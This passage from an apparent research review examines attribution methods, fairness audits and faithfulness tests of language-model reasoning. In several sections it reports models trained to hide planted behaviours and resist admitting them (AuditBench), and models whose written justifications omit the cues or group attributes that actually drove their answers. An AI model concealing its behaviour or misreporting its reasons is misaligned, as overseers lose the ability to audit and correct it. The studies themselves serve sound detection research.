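The second factor corresponds to the second number in Lopardo and colleagues' formulas, which attention weights alone leave out.

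Eshuijs and colleagues compared the scores of a planted name with those of random names in the same reviews. The new method and LIME separated the two about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. The new method left a wider gap between the scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold for flagging a name. It also needs only one model run, while LIME used 3,000. When the researchers switched off the selected attention heads, the average loss of accuracy from misleading names fell from 30 percentage points to 6, and accuracy on the original reviews barely changed.

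The method has a weakness in longer texts, where a language model can gather information about a whole sentence at its final full stop. If a head reads the information there, the full stop gets the high score instead of the words that supplied the information. The comparison also tested only whether a name the researchers had chosen stood out, so it doesn't show that an auditor would notice the name without already suspecting it.

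### Explanation methods with preferences of their own

Planted shortcuts test whether a method finds a signal. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) instead tested what methods highlight when there is no signal. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. No token or position was related to the label, so the top-ranked token should have appeared equally often at each of the 20 positions.

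Kamp and colleagues found that the spread was uneven, and measured its distance from an even spread on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (the maximum). For BERT, plain gradients scored 0.39 to 0.53 and LIME 0.15 to 0.24. For ModernBERT, plain gradients showed a strong preference for the first token on one dataset (0.66) but almost no preference on another (0.05). Explanations for ModernBERT generally depended less on a token's position than those for BERT, but more on which token it was.

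Some of these preferences may come from the models, because a network trained on random labels still computes its output from the input. Kamp and colleagues argue that the methods must contribute too, since they give different results for the same model. But methods that measure different things can give different results without either being wrong, so this experiment cannot show how much of the preference is error.

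They also trained the models to detect statements about causes, using three-sentence texts with the sentences in every possible order. Either all three sentences stated a cause or none did. Both models performed almost perfectly. BERT's explanations favoured the last sentence, most clearly in texts with no causal statement, which had no strong signal to highlight. Harmless comments may pose the same problem for an auditor, because they contain no insult to account for the score.

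An explanation method that favours certain positions could produce false evidence of gender bias. Many biographies have "She" or "He" at the start of a sentence, so a method that favours early tokens could rank the pronoun highly even if the classifier ignored it. One way to check is to retrain the classifier on shuffled labels and see how often the pronoun still ranks first.

### Tests on larger language models

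The largest experiments with planted behaviour in 2026 did not test word attributions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and further training made it less likely to admit the behaviour. A second language model then investigated each version and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

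With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the target's internal activity improved results for some versions and worsened them for others. The average success rate across tools also depended on how researchers had planted the behaviour, ranging from 51.3% for the easiest type of training to 22.2% for the hardest.

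One behaviour resembled unequal treatment of groups. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that read the model's internal activity helped. Once the investigator had a tool that made the model write many example user messages, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs in two of the model versions. Some of the imagined users mentioned working at Anthropic, which suggested a group to test. The investigator then confirmed the difference with a counterfactual comparison of how the model treated people from different companies.

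Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, used word attributions for the same purpose, but on shortcuts that nobody had planted. They tested small models (up to about 500 million parameters) that classified film reviews, news articles and software issues. An attribution method identified important words, and a language model made edits there that were meant to preserve the text's meaning. Checks then rejected edits that seemed to change the meaning or read unnaturally. This approach produced 2.3 times as many verified prediction changes as edits chosen by simple rules, and showed that some models relied too heavily on names.

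A classifier can be right to change its prediction after an edit. For example, one of Chen and Besenk's example edits turns "a fresh perspective" into "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and a good sentiment classifier might well change its answer. Human annotators judged most of the edits that passed the checks to be valid, but an auditor would still need to read them.

### From planted words to social bias

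Social biases in trained models are harder to find than planted markers. A marker is one or two tokens that decide the label outright, whereas gender usually shifts a prediction only slightly and can affect wording throughout a biography. De-Arteaga and colleagues could still predict gender from many biographies after deleting names and pronouns.

Suppose that 40 words in a woman's biography each lower her score for "surgeon" by 0.01, and five medical terms each raise it by 0.05. The 40 words lower the score by 0.40 in total, more than the 0.25 that the medical terms add. But a list of the five most important words would contain only the medical terms. The list would hide the bias even if the explanation method found every planted marker and scored all 45 words correctly.

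Failure to find a planted marker is more informative than success. If a method misses a word that completely determines the label, auditors have little reason to trust it to find a weaker cue in the same type of model. Before an audit, an auditor with access to the training data can therefore train a copy of the model with a planted shortcut that resembles the suspected bias, and discard the methods that fail to find it.

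The actor experiment came closer to a realistic bias by making the correlation rare and imperfect, but it still concerned one name at a time. None of these text experiments spread a planted bias across dozens of weakly related words. It is also uncertain how well the tests on larger models represent natural biases. Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviour planted through narrow training may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops more diffusely, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to those that arise naturally.

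## Measurements on hate speech and occupation classifiers

Researchers don't plant the biases in ordinary classifiers, so to test explanations of these classifiers they need another way to know which predictions are biased. Wang and colleagues used individual unfairness, which is how much a prediction changes when the group named in the text is replaced with another. A useful explanation method should give the group's name a high score in comments where this change is large.

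The study tested five models on two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, were trained on several thousand labelled comments. Three language models with three to eight billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) were given instructions and answered yes or no. Every comment named a race (black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). The study covered 16 variants of attribution methods. It left out models that reason before they answer, because their attributions fell mainly on the reasoning instead of the comment.

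Explanations were useful for detecting biased predictions and helped to reduce some kinds of bias during training. They were worse than measuring unfairness directly for picking the fairest model.

### Finding biased predictions

Wang and colleagues checked how closely reliance scores tracked individual unfairness. A comment's reliance score is the score furthest from zero among its sensitive words. They calculated the correlation separately for each combination of group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values. An average of 1 means the scores track unfairness perfectly, and 0 means the two are unrelated. The table gives results for race in Civil Comments.

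| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients (L2) | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input (L2) | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients (mean) | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient times input (mean) | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
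| Gradient (mean) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The L2 variants ignore the direction of a word's effect. Wang and colleagues think the mean variants did worse because they have to get that direction right.

Even the best correlations are moderate. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for 44% of the variation in individual unfairness, and one of 0.32 accounts for 10%. Because of the absolute values, even scores unrelated to unfairness would give a small positive result, about 0.025 with 4,000 comments divided among four combinations of group and label. Kernel SHAP therefore did no better than chance on Qwen3-4B. This may not be a fault of Shapley values, because Kernel SHAP's estimates of them were probably rough.

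The pattern was similar in the second collection of comments, in language models not trained on human values, and when models judged the sentiment of 1,000 tweets about men or women. In another test, Wang and colleagues measured unfairness by swapping words from a list of 222 per gender, but looked only at the scores of "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her". The correlations hardly changed. This is encouraging for auditors with incomplete word lists, but pronouns are among the most common gendered words, so these five probably still covered many of the comments.

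### How the design favours some methods

Occlusion and the swap test ask nearly the same question:

occlusion score = f(x) − f(x without the group's name)

effect of a swap = f(x) − f(x with another group's name)

With two groups, individual unfairness is the absolute value of the second line. If the model treats a comment with the name removed like a comment about the other group, the two lines have the same value. Occlusion therefore did well partly because it resembles the measure it was tested against. This resemblance can't explain the whole result, because gradient methods also did reasonably well without removing or replacing any words.

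A model's confidence may explain another part of it. Suppose that swapping the group lowers the log-odds of "toxic" by 0.2 in two comments. If the model gives the first comment a 50% probability of being toxic, the swap lowers that probability by 5 percentage points. If it gives the second a 99% probability, the swap lowers it by only 0.2 points. The gradient of the probability with respect to each word also shrinks as the model becomes more confident, so a high gradient norm may show only that the model is undecided. Ranking the comments by the model's uncertainty alone would show how much the attributions add.

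The word list also makes the task easier than a real audit. An auditor who has such a list can run the swap test directly, which takes one extra model run per comment for race or gender and two for religion. The study does not show whether auditors can use attributions to find biases involving words that nobody has listed.

The automatic test also does not measure whether a person reading a short explanation would notice the bias, because the reliance score uses the identity word even if it ranks too low to appear in the explanation. In a small separate study, Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations help people spot biased predictions.

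### Faithfulness did not predict success

Wang and colleagues tested whether the most faithful explanation methods are also the best at finding bias, using two common measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's probability for its prediction falls after masking the top-ranked words, and sufficiency is how far it falls after keeping only those words. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The researchers masked or kept 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and combined the results.

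On BERT, DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through the layers of the network, had the best values on both measures. Its comprehensiveness was 16.08, compared with 4.50 for attention weights, but its correlation with individual unfairness was only 0.40, compared with 0.62 for attention. The contrast was even clearer for occlusion. Ignoring the signs of its scores lowered comprehensiveness from 13.16 to 0.79, because the top-ranked words then included some that opposed the prediction. Yet the correlation with unfairness rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.66.

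Wang and colleagues conclude that auditors should not choose an explanation method by its faithfulness scores. Their figures support this more strongly for BERT than for Qwen3-4B. Across the 15 methods tested on each model, the rank correlation between comprehensiveness, a faithfulness score, and success at finding bias works out to about −0.04 for BERT but 0.56 for Qwen3-4B.

The result does not mean that an auditor can ignore faithfulness. The faithfulness measures assess how a method ranks all the words in a comment, while the bias test uses the score of one word. A method can be right about "Muslim" and wrong about the other thirty words, or the reverse. The measures are also imperfect, because masking words creates unfamiliar inputs.

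### Language models as judges of bias

Wang and colleagues also compared attributions with the judgments of two language models on 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments about race. The judges were Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. In one version of the test, the researchers asked the judge whether stereotypes or biases had influenced the prediction. In another, they asked it for the five words that had mattered most and checked whether these included an identity word.

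| Way of flagging predictions | Number flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest half by gradient norm | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |

The half of the predictions with the highest gradient norms accounted for about 98% of the total individual unfairness. The few predictions flagged by Qwen3-4B's yes-or-no answers were much fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B was better at identifying unfair predictions, but it flagged only a tenth of all predictions. Asking for ten words instead of five made the flagged and unflagged predictions more alike, because longer lists are more likely to include an identity word that had little effect.

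The comparison favours the gradient norm in one respect. The judges had to decide whether the model had relied on a stereotype, but they were scored against the effect of a swap. A swap can change the probability without any stereotype, for example if one group's name is rarer in the training data. Both judges also date from 2025, so their failures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

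### Choosing the fairest model

A company with several versions of a classifier might want to use the one that relies least on identity words. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on seven versions of each smaller model, one ordinary and six debiased in different ways, and on four different prompts for each language model. They ranked the versions by their average reliance on sensitive words in a validation set, usually 500 comments for race or gender and 200 for religion, and compared this ranking with individual unfairness on separate test comments.

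As a baseline, Wang and colleagues ranked the versions by individual unfairness on the same validation set. No attribution method matched this baseline consistently. For the language models in the main comparison, the baseline put all four prompts in the correct order for every type of bias. It was also the best at identifying the fairest version. Since the swap test usually takes less computing time too, they advise against using attributions for this purpose.

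A method can detect bias within one model and still fail to compare two models. Suppose three comments have the following values:

| Comment | Gradient norm, model A | Unfairness, model A | Gradient norm, model B | Unfairness, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Within each model, the gradient norm tracks unfairness perfectly. But model B has twice the average norm of the other model and half the unfairness, so a company that chose the model with the lower norm would get the less fair one. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes the attributions in ways that make comparisons between models unreliable.

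Neither attributions nor the disparity in the validation set ranked the models by group disparity on the test comments better than chance. Small samples may be one reason. If a model wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments about each of two groups, and a tester has 100 such comments per group, the measured rates will typically differ by a few percentage points by chance. Many of the real differences between the models were no larger than this.

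### Training a classifier to rely less on identity words

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, introduced a way of using attributions to change a hate speech classifier during training. They worked with posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. A simple linear classifier gave high weights to words such as "muslim", "black" and "homosexual", and they collected 25 of these identity words. They then trained BERT with an added penalty:

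training loss = classification loss + α × sum over identity words of (importance of the word)²

α sets the strength of the penalty. To measure the word's importance, they masked it and recorded the change in the gap between the model's raw scores for "hate" and "not hate". They averaged this change over many versions of the sentence in which a language model had replaced the neighbouring words.

The averaging matters because a good classifier should not ignore identity words altogether. Suppose "Muslim" raises the score by 1 next to words such as "vermin" and lowers it by 1 in neutral contexts, and both contexts are equally common in the sampled versions. The average and the penalty are then zero, so the classifier can still use the word in combination with others.

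To count false alarms, Kennedy and colleagues ran the classifiers on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the identity words and, they assumed, no hate speech. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged.

| Training method | F1 on Gab posts | New York Times articles correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
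| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Identity words deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1% |

The stronger penalty reduced false alarms from about 22% to 10% of the articles. This was about the same reduction as deleting the words achieved, but the penalty lowered accuracy less on the Gab posts. A version that measured importance without varying the neighbouring words had an F1 of only 64.1, which fits the argument for averaging. The F1 scores varied by one to three points between training runs, so the apparent gain with the weaker penalty could be chance. When trained on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the ordinary classifier already left 92.3% of the articles unflagged, and the stronger penalty raised this to 95.4%.

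Wang and colleagues extended the approach to more attribution methods and more measures of fairness. They chose α by its balance of accuracy and fairness on validation data. Across models and types of bias, the penalties consistently reduced the disparity in false negative rates, the share of toxic comments that a classifier misses. Several methods did so with little or no loss of accuracy. But the penalties did not improve every measure, as the results for integrated gradients on BERT and race show:

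| Measure | Ordinary model | With penalty (L1) | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity in false negative rates | 8.85 | 2.14 | 77.98% |
| Individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 78.37% |
| Disparity in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 78.55% |
| Disparity in false positive rates | 1.04 | 3.34 | 78.55% |

The ordinary model's accuracy was 78.97%. The researchers chose α separately for each measure, so the rows do not all come from the same model. A website has to choose one model and accept its results on every measure.

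Training on copies of the comments with the groups swapped is a simpler way to reduce individual unfairness. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT this way, individual unfairness for race was about 0.55, compared with 1.47 at best with a penalty on gradient times input. Combining the two methods reduced it to 0.001. However, they give no accuracies for the combined models, and a model that gave every comment the same score would have an individual unfairness of zero.

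Both the penalty and the swapped copies depend on a list of identity words, so a classifier can still use correlated words that are not on the list.

### Explanations of debiased models

Developers can train a model so that explanations understate its bias, as Balkır and colleagues and the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) note. A penalty on attributions might have the same effect by accident, because it rewards low attribution scores on identity words directly and fairness only indirectly. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the detection test on BERT models they had trained with such penalties to reduce racial bias.

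Occlusion, gradient norms and the L2 variant of gradient times input stayed about as informative as before, or became more so. Attention weights became much less informative, especially in models with a penalty on attention. Integrated gradients also became somewhat less informative when the penalty used a gradient method. An auditor who knows how a developer debiased a model should therefore not rely on the same kind of attribution to check it.

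The correlation in this test does not depend on the overall size of the scores. If a penalty cut every identity word's score to a tenth of its value, the correlation would stay the same, and the highest scores would still point to the most biased predictions. But an auditor who looked only at the size of the scores might conclude that the bias had almost disappeared. The models in this test were not trained to deceive, and Wang and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold under deliberate manipulation.

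### Plausible explanations of biographies and court cases

Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, asked whether fairer models have more plausible explanations. Their data were 10,000 biographies from Bias in Bios, covering five medical occupations, and 4,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They compared men with women in the biographies, and Eastern European defendant states with the rest in the court cases. They trained RoBERTa normally, with five methods meant to improve fairness, and with three methods that first select a few words or paragraphs and show the classifier only those.

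Plausibility measures how many of the words that people marked as important in 100 biographies were also among the model's top-ranked words. The gap in the next table is the difference in average F1 between men and women. The third column shows how often a second classifier correctly predicted a person's gender from the trained model's internal representation of their biography.

| Training method | Gap | Gender recovered | Overlap with people's choices |
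|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0 | 93.2% | 52.0% |
| Gender-neutral names and pronouns | 4.2 | 65.4% | 48.7% |
| Penalty on overconfident predictions | 1.0 | 96.0% | 49.4% |

The model with the smallest gap had less plausible explanations than the ordinary model, and its representation revealed gender more clearly. Making names and pronouns neutral hid much of the information about gender but doubled the gap. This wider gap is consistent with an earlier warning by Balkır and colleagues that checking models for words associated with protected groups encourages "colourblind" models, which ignore those words without necessarily treating people fairly.

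The court cases showed no simple relationship either. One paragraph-selection method raised the overlap with the reference explanations from 48.8% to 57.1%, while the gap between the two groups of states rose from 0.2 to 0.6 points. An automatic procedure, rather than human readers, produced the reference explanations, so overlap with them is weaker evidence of plausibility.

Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explainability are independent. Their evidence from real biographies is fairly weak because the differences are small and some groups are tiny. If the 1,000 test biographies have the same proportions as the training data, only about 19 describe male nurses.

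Their experiment with an artificial imbalance gave much clearer results. In its training data, all nurses and psychologists were women, and all surgeons, dentists and physicians were men. The ordinary model then had an F1 of zero for male nurses and 14.8 for female surgeons. With neutral names and pronouns, these scores rose to 61.5 and 69.1. In the models whose input still contained gendered words, the attributions exposed the problem, since "she" and "her" counted in favour of "nurse" and "he" counted against it.

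These findings do not conflict with attributions' success in finding biased comments. Brandl and colleagues asked whether the explanations resembled people's reasons and whether performance differed between groups. Wang and colleagues asked whether a word's score tracked the effect of swapping that word. An explanation can differ from people's reasons and still correctly show that the pronoun affected the prediction.

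A later experiment on the same court's cases measured faithfulness instead of plausibility. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a legal version of BERT with a penalty meant to weaken stereotypes about how warm or competent groups are. The average difference in how often the model predicted a violation between cases that mentioned ethnic minorities and other cases hardly changed, from 11.9 to 11.7 percentage points. But the explanations scored worse on sufficiency. When the researchers kept only the top 5% of words, the model's probability changed by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.128 without the penalty. Pairing the penalty's words at random had much the same effect, so the stereotypes did not cause the worse score.

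The drop in faithfulness is hard to interpret. In the ordinary model, keeping 10% of the words instead of 1% changed the sufficiency score only from 0.129 to 0.128, so the score may mostly reflect how the model reacts to text that is almost entirely mask tokens. The grouping is also crude, because a keyword in a judgment does not establish the applicant's ethnicity. El Kacemi and colleagues still have good reason to recommend measuring fairness directly, since the explanation scores changed and the disparity did not.

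### When a group's name has too little effect

Most of these studies treat a high score for an identity word as the warning sign. A classifier can also be unfair because a group's name has too little effect. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found this in language models that they tested in September 2026. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck and filled each one with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four language models from Chinese developers then decided whether each sentence was hate speech. For each group, they calculated:

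excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six groups)

All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95%. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash did so 4.4 points more often. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly covered sex reduced these gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but changes this small could be due to chance. The definition did not mention immigrants, and Hy4's excess error for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points when it was added.

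The models also gave different reasons depending on the group. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, it treated the statement as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected-group status when the same statement was about another group. These reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but the answers themselves are evidence of unequal treatment.

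Word attributions could easily miss this kind of unfairness. Suppose a classifier gives "I can't stand these ___" a toxicity score of 0.40 when the blank is filled with a mask token or "women", and 0.90 when it is filled with "Muslims" or "immigrants". With a threshold of 0.50, the classifier misses the statement about women. Occlusion gives "women" a score of zero, so the explanation shows no reliance on the word. It gives "Muslims" a score of 0.50, which looks suspicious even though the classifier flagged that statement correctly. The swap test reveals the problem because individual unfairness is 50 percentage points for the statement about women and 25 for the one about Muslims.

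Identical templates also help separate bias from differences in the test material. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of all HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes only for some groups. On the shared templates, the excess error rate for sentences about Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. The templates are short and artificial, so Wang and Song's figures do not measure how often these models miss hate against women in real posts.

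## Tests of the reasons that language models give for their decisions

A language model can explain a decision in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a list of word scores. Many models write a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the answer, and researchers often treat it as an account of how the model decided. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimated that 21.7% treated it this way, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

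These reasons can be plausible and still leave out what decided the case. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, and repeated the question 100 times. One was a highly intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and is good at solving problems. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, up from 26%. Its explanations never mentioned gender. One answer justified choosing the younger woman by her problem-solving skills, and another justified choosing the older woman by her age and experience.

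This is a counterfactual test with one extra step, which is to check whether the model's reasons mention the attribute that the tester changed.

### The first tests

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, the researchers reordered the answer options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position for new questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to Barez and colleagues, and the models wrote detailed justifications of their wrong answers without ever mentioning the pattern.

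In another experiment, Turpin and colleagues asked models ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups. They added weak evidence, such as what each person was doing or saying, that could make either one a slightly more plausible answer. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models often gave the stereotyped answer and rationalised it without mentioning the stereotyped feature.

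Matton and colleagues repeated this experiment on 30 of the questions with a measure that covers every part of a question:

faithfulness = correlation between the effect of changing each part on the answers and the share of explanations that cite that part

In one question, a low-income man asks for help with the measurements for a bake sale while a rich man checks the oven. The model has to say who is generally incompetent, and "undetermined" is one of the options. GPT-4o almost always chose "undetermined" and cited the ambiguity of the question. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it frequently chose the man who was asking for help. On a scale where 0 means no change, wealth had an effect of 0.64 on its answers and what the men were doing had an effect of 0.03, yet GPT-4o always cited what the men were doing and never cited wealth.

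Matton and colleagues think that safety training had taught the model to avoid judging people once a question mentions their social group, so the omitted factor here was probably not a prejudice. This kind of test shows that the stated reasons are incomplete but does not explain why.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that developers train to write long chains of thought, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested three of them. They added a cue to exam questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and kept the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. A second model then judged whether the chain of thought described the cue's influence. The chain of thought had to suggest that the model would have answered differently without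 the cue, so repeating the cue was not enough.

DeepSeek-R1 met this standard in 59% of its switched answers, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model. The rate depended heavily on the cue. When a black square marked the suggested answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the square's influence 25% of the time. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", all the models almost never described the reply's influence. In another 2025 test that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged an inserted answer about 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 25%.

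Training can raise these rates. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, rewarded small models when their stated reasoning matched measurements of their internal activity. In tests with misleading hints, the models learned to report a hint's influence more often without changing how they reached their answers.

Chua and Evans acknowledge that their cues are artificial. A model can openly weigh a professor's opinion as evidence, whereas an applicant's name or religion is a background detail. Success with the first kind of influence may not carry over to the second.

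### An automated search for unmentioned biases

In most of these tests, the researchers chose in advance which influence to look for. Matton and colleagues instead had a language model list the parts of each question and suggest other values for them. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, also automated the choice, and tested each factor on hundreds or thousands of applications. They were looking for what they call unverbalized biases. A factor is an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

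- Changing the factor shifts the model's decisions in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain.
- The model cites the factor as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs in which its decision flipped.

Restating a detail from the application does not count as citing it, but dismissing it as "not a factor" does.

The researchers tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. Each model decided whether to interview job applicants (1,336 CVs), approve loans (2,500 applications) and admit students (1,500 applications). The loan and student applications were synthetic. For each task, the search worked as follows:

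1. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 applications and proposes factors that might sway a biased person. It does not see any of the tested model's answers.
2. For each factor, another model writes two versions of an application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. A third model checks samples of these pairs, and the researchers drop factors whose edits change too much else.
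3. The tested model decides on the original applications. Factors that it cites in more than 30% of its answers drop out, because they are not hidden.
4. The tested model decides on both versions of each application, starting with about 200 pairs and adding more in stages. A statistical test and a check of the stated reasons follow each stage.

The hiring CVs came from Karvonen and Marks, who had chosen which attributes to test and found effects of gender and race. The automated search also found these effects.

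The search cost about $5,000 for all models and tasks, or about $97 for each of its 52 results. Early stopping saved about a third of the cost. The search partly answers the objection by Balkır and colleagues that people use explanations only where they already suspect a bias, but it can only test factors that o3 generates.

### The statistics of the loan case

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants more often when one added sentence gave them a minority religion instead of a majority one. The difference was 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 pairs, and Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

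McNemar's test, which the researchers used, considers only the pairs in which the decision flipped. The following counts match the published figures:

| | Approved with majority religion | Rejected with majority religion |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with minority religion | same decision | 226 |
| Rejected with minority religion | 133 | same decision |

The difference is 226 − 133 = 93 approvals, or 3.7% of 2,500. If religion made no difference, each of the 359 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and the difference would typically be about √359 ≈ 19. The test squares the ratio of the two:

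statistic = (226 − 133)² / (226 + 133) = 8,649 / 359 ≈ 24

For a single test at the usual 5% level, a statistic above 3.8 is significant. But 84 factors reached this stage for Claude's loan decisions, and if all of them were irrelevant, about four would still pass by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. This raises the required statistic to about 11.8, which religion still easily exceeds.

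The statistics for the stated reasons are less clear. The models' answers vary randomly from run to run, and the researchers collected only one answer per version, so some decisions would have flipped even between identical applications. If all 133 flips against minority religions were due to chance, about 133 of the flips in their favour probably were too. That would leave 93 of the 359 flips caused by religion. A model that cited religion in those 93 pairs and no others would have a rate of 26%, below the 30% threshold, and would count as having an unverbalized bias even though it cited religion every time religion changed the decision. Claude's rate of 12.4% corresponds to about 45 pairs, so in principle it could have cited religion in almost half of the decisions that religion affected.

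The evidence is much stronger for ethnicity. Stating that a loan applicant belonged to a minority ethnic group raised Claude's approval rate by 6.0 percentage points across 1,490 pairs. The published p-value implies about 150 flips, of which about 90 remain after subtracting chance flips in the same way. Claude cited ethnicity in two or three of the flipped pairs (1.7%). In one pair, the applicant was a janitor earning $156,564. Claude suspected fraud when the application called him Caucasian, because the income was so high for a janitor, but described the income as strong and approved the loan when the application called him African American.

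### Which factors the search found

These are some of the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found. The last column is the share of flipped pairs in which the model cited the factor.

| Task | Model | Favoured version | Effect (points) | Factor cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female name and pronouns | 4.3 | 10.9% |
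| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Loans | Gemma 3 12B | English without errors | 3.5 | 1.0% |

The researchers counted 22 gender effects in the six models other than Grok, all favouring women, and 21 effects of race, ethnicity or religion, all favouring minorities. In hiring, the effects in the second group came mainly from names associated with Black Americans. The 43 results are not independent, because the search often tested one bias with several kinds of edit, such as changing a first name or only the pronouns. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older biases, but they have no direct evidence for this. All the hiring decisions were for software engineering jobs, so the results don't show whether the models would favour women in other occupations.

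Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or not, and treat each finding as something to check further. A lender has no good reason to consider an applicant's religion. An employer may reasonably prefer someone who speaks Spanish, although the job description in this test did not mention languages. Grammatical errors are weak evidence of whether someone will repay a loan, and penalising them may disadvantage people who grew up speaking another language. English proficiency can therefore act as a proxy for national origin.

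A factor can also be unfair when the model mentions it openly, and an auditor who reads only the list of unverbalized biases would miss it. In one hiring test, correct English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, far more than any effect in the table, but the search did not report it because the model cited language in 79% of its answers. Grok had no unverbalized biases in admissions, largely because it often discusses such factors. In the test of one factor, it mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. In one answer, it inferred from a first name that the applicant probably belonged to a minority and wrote that this "adds diversity value".

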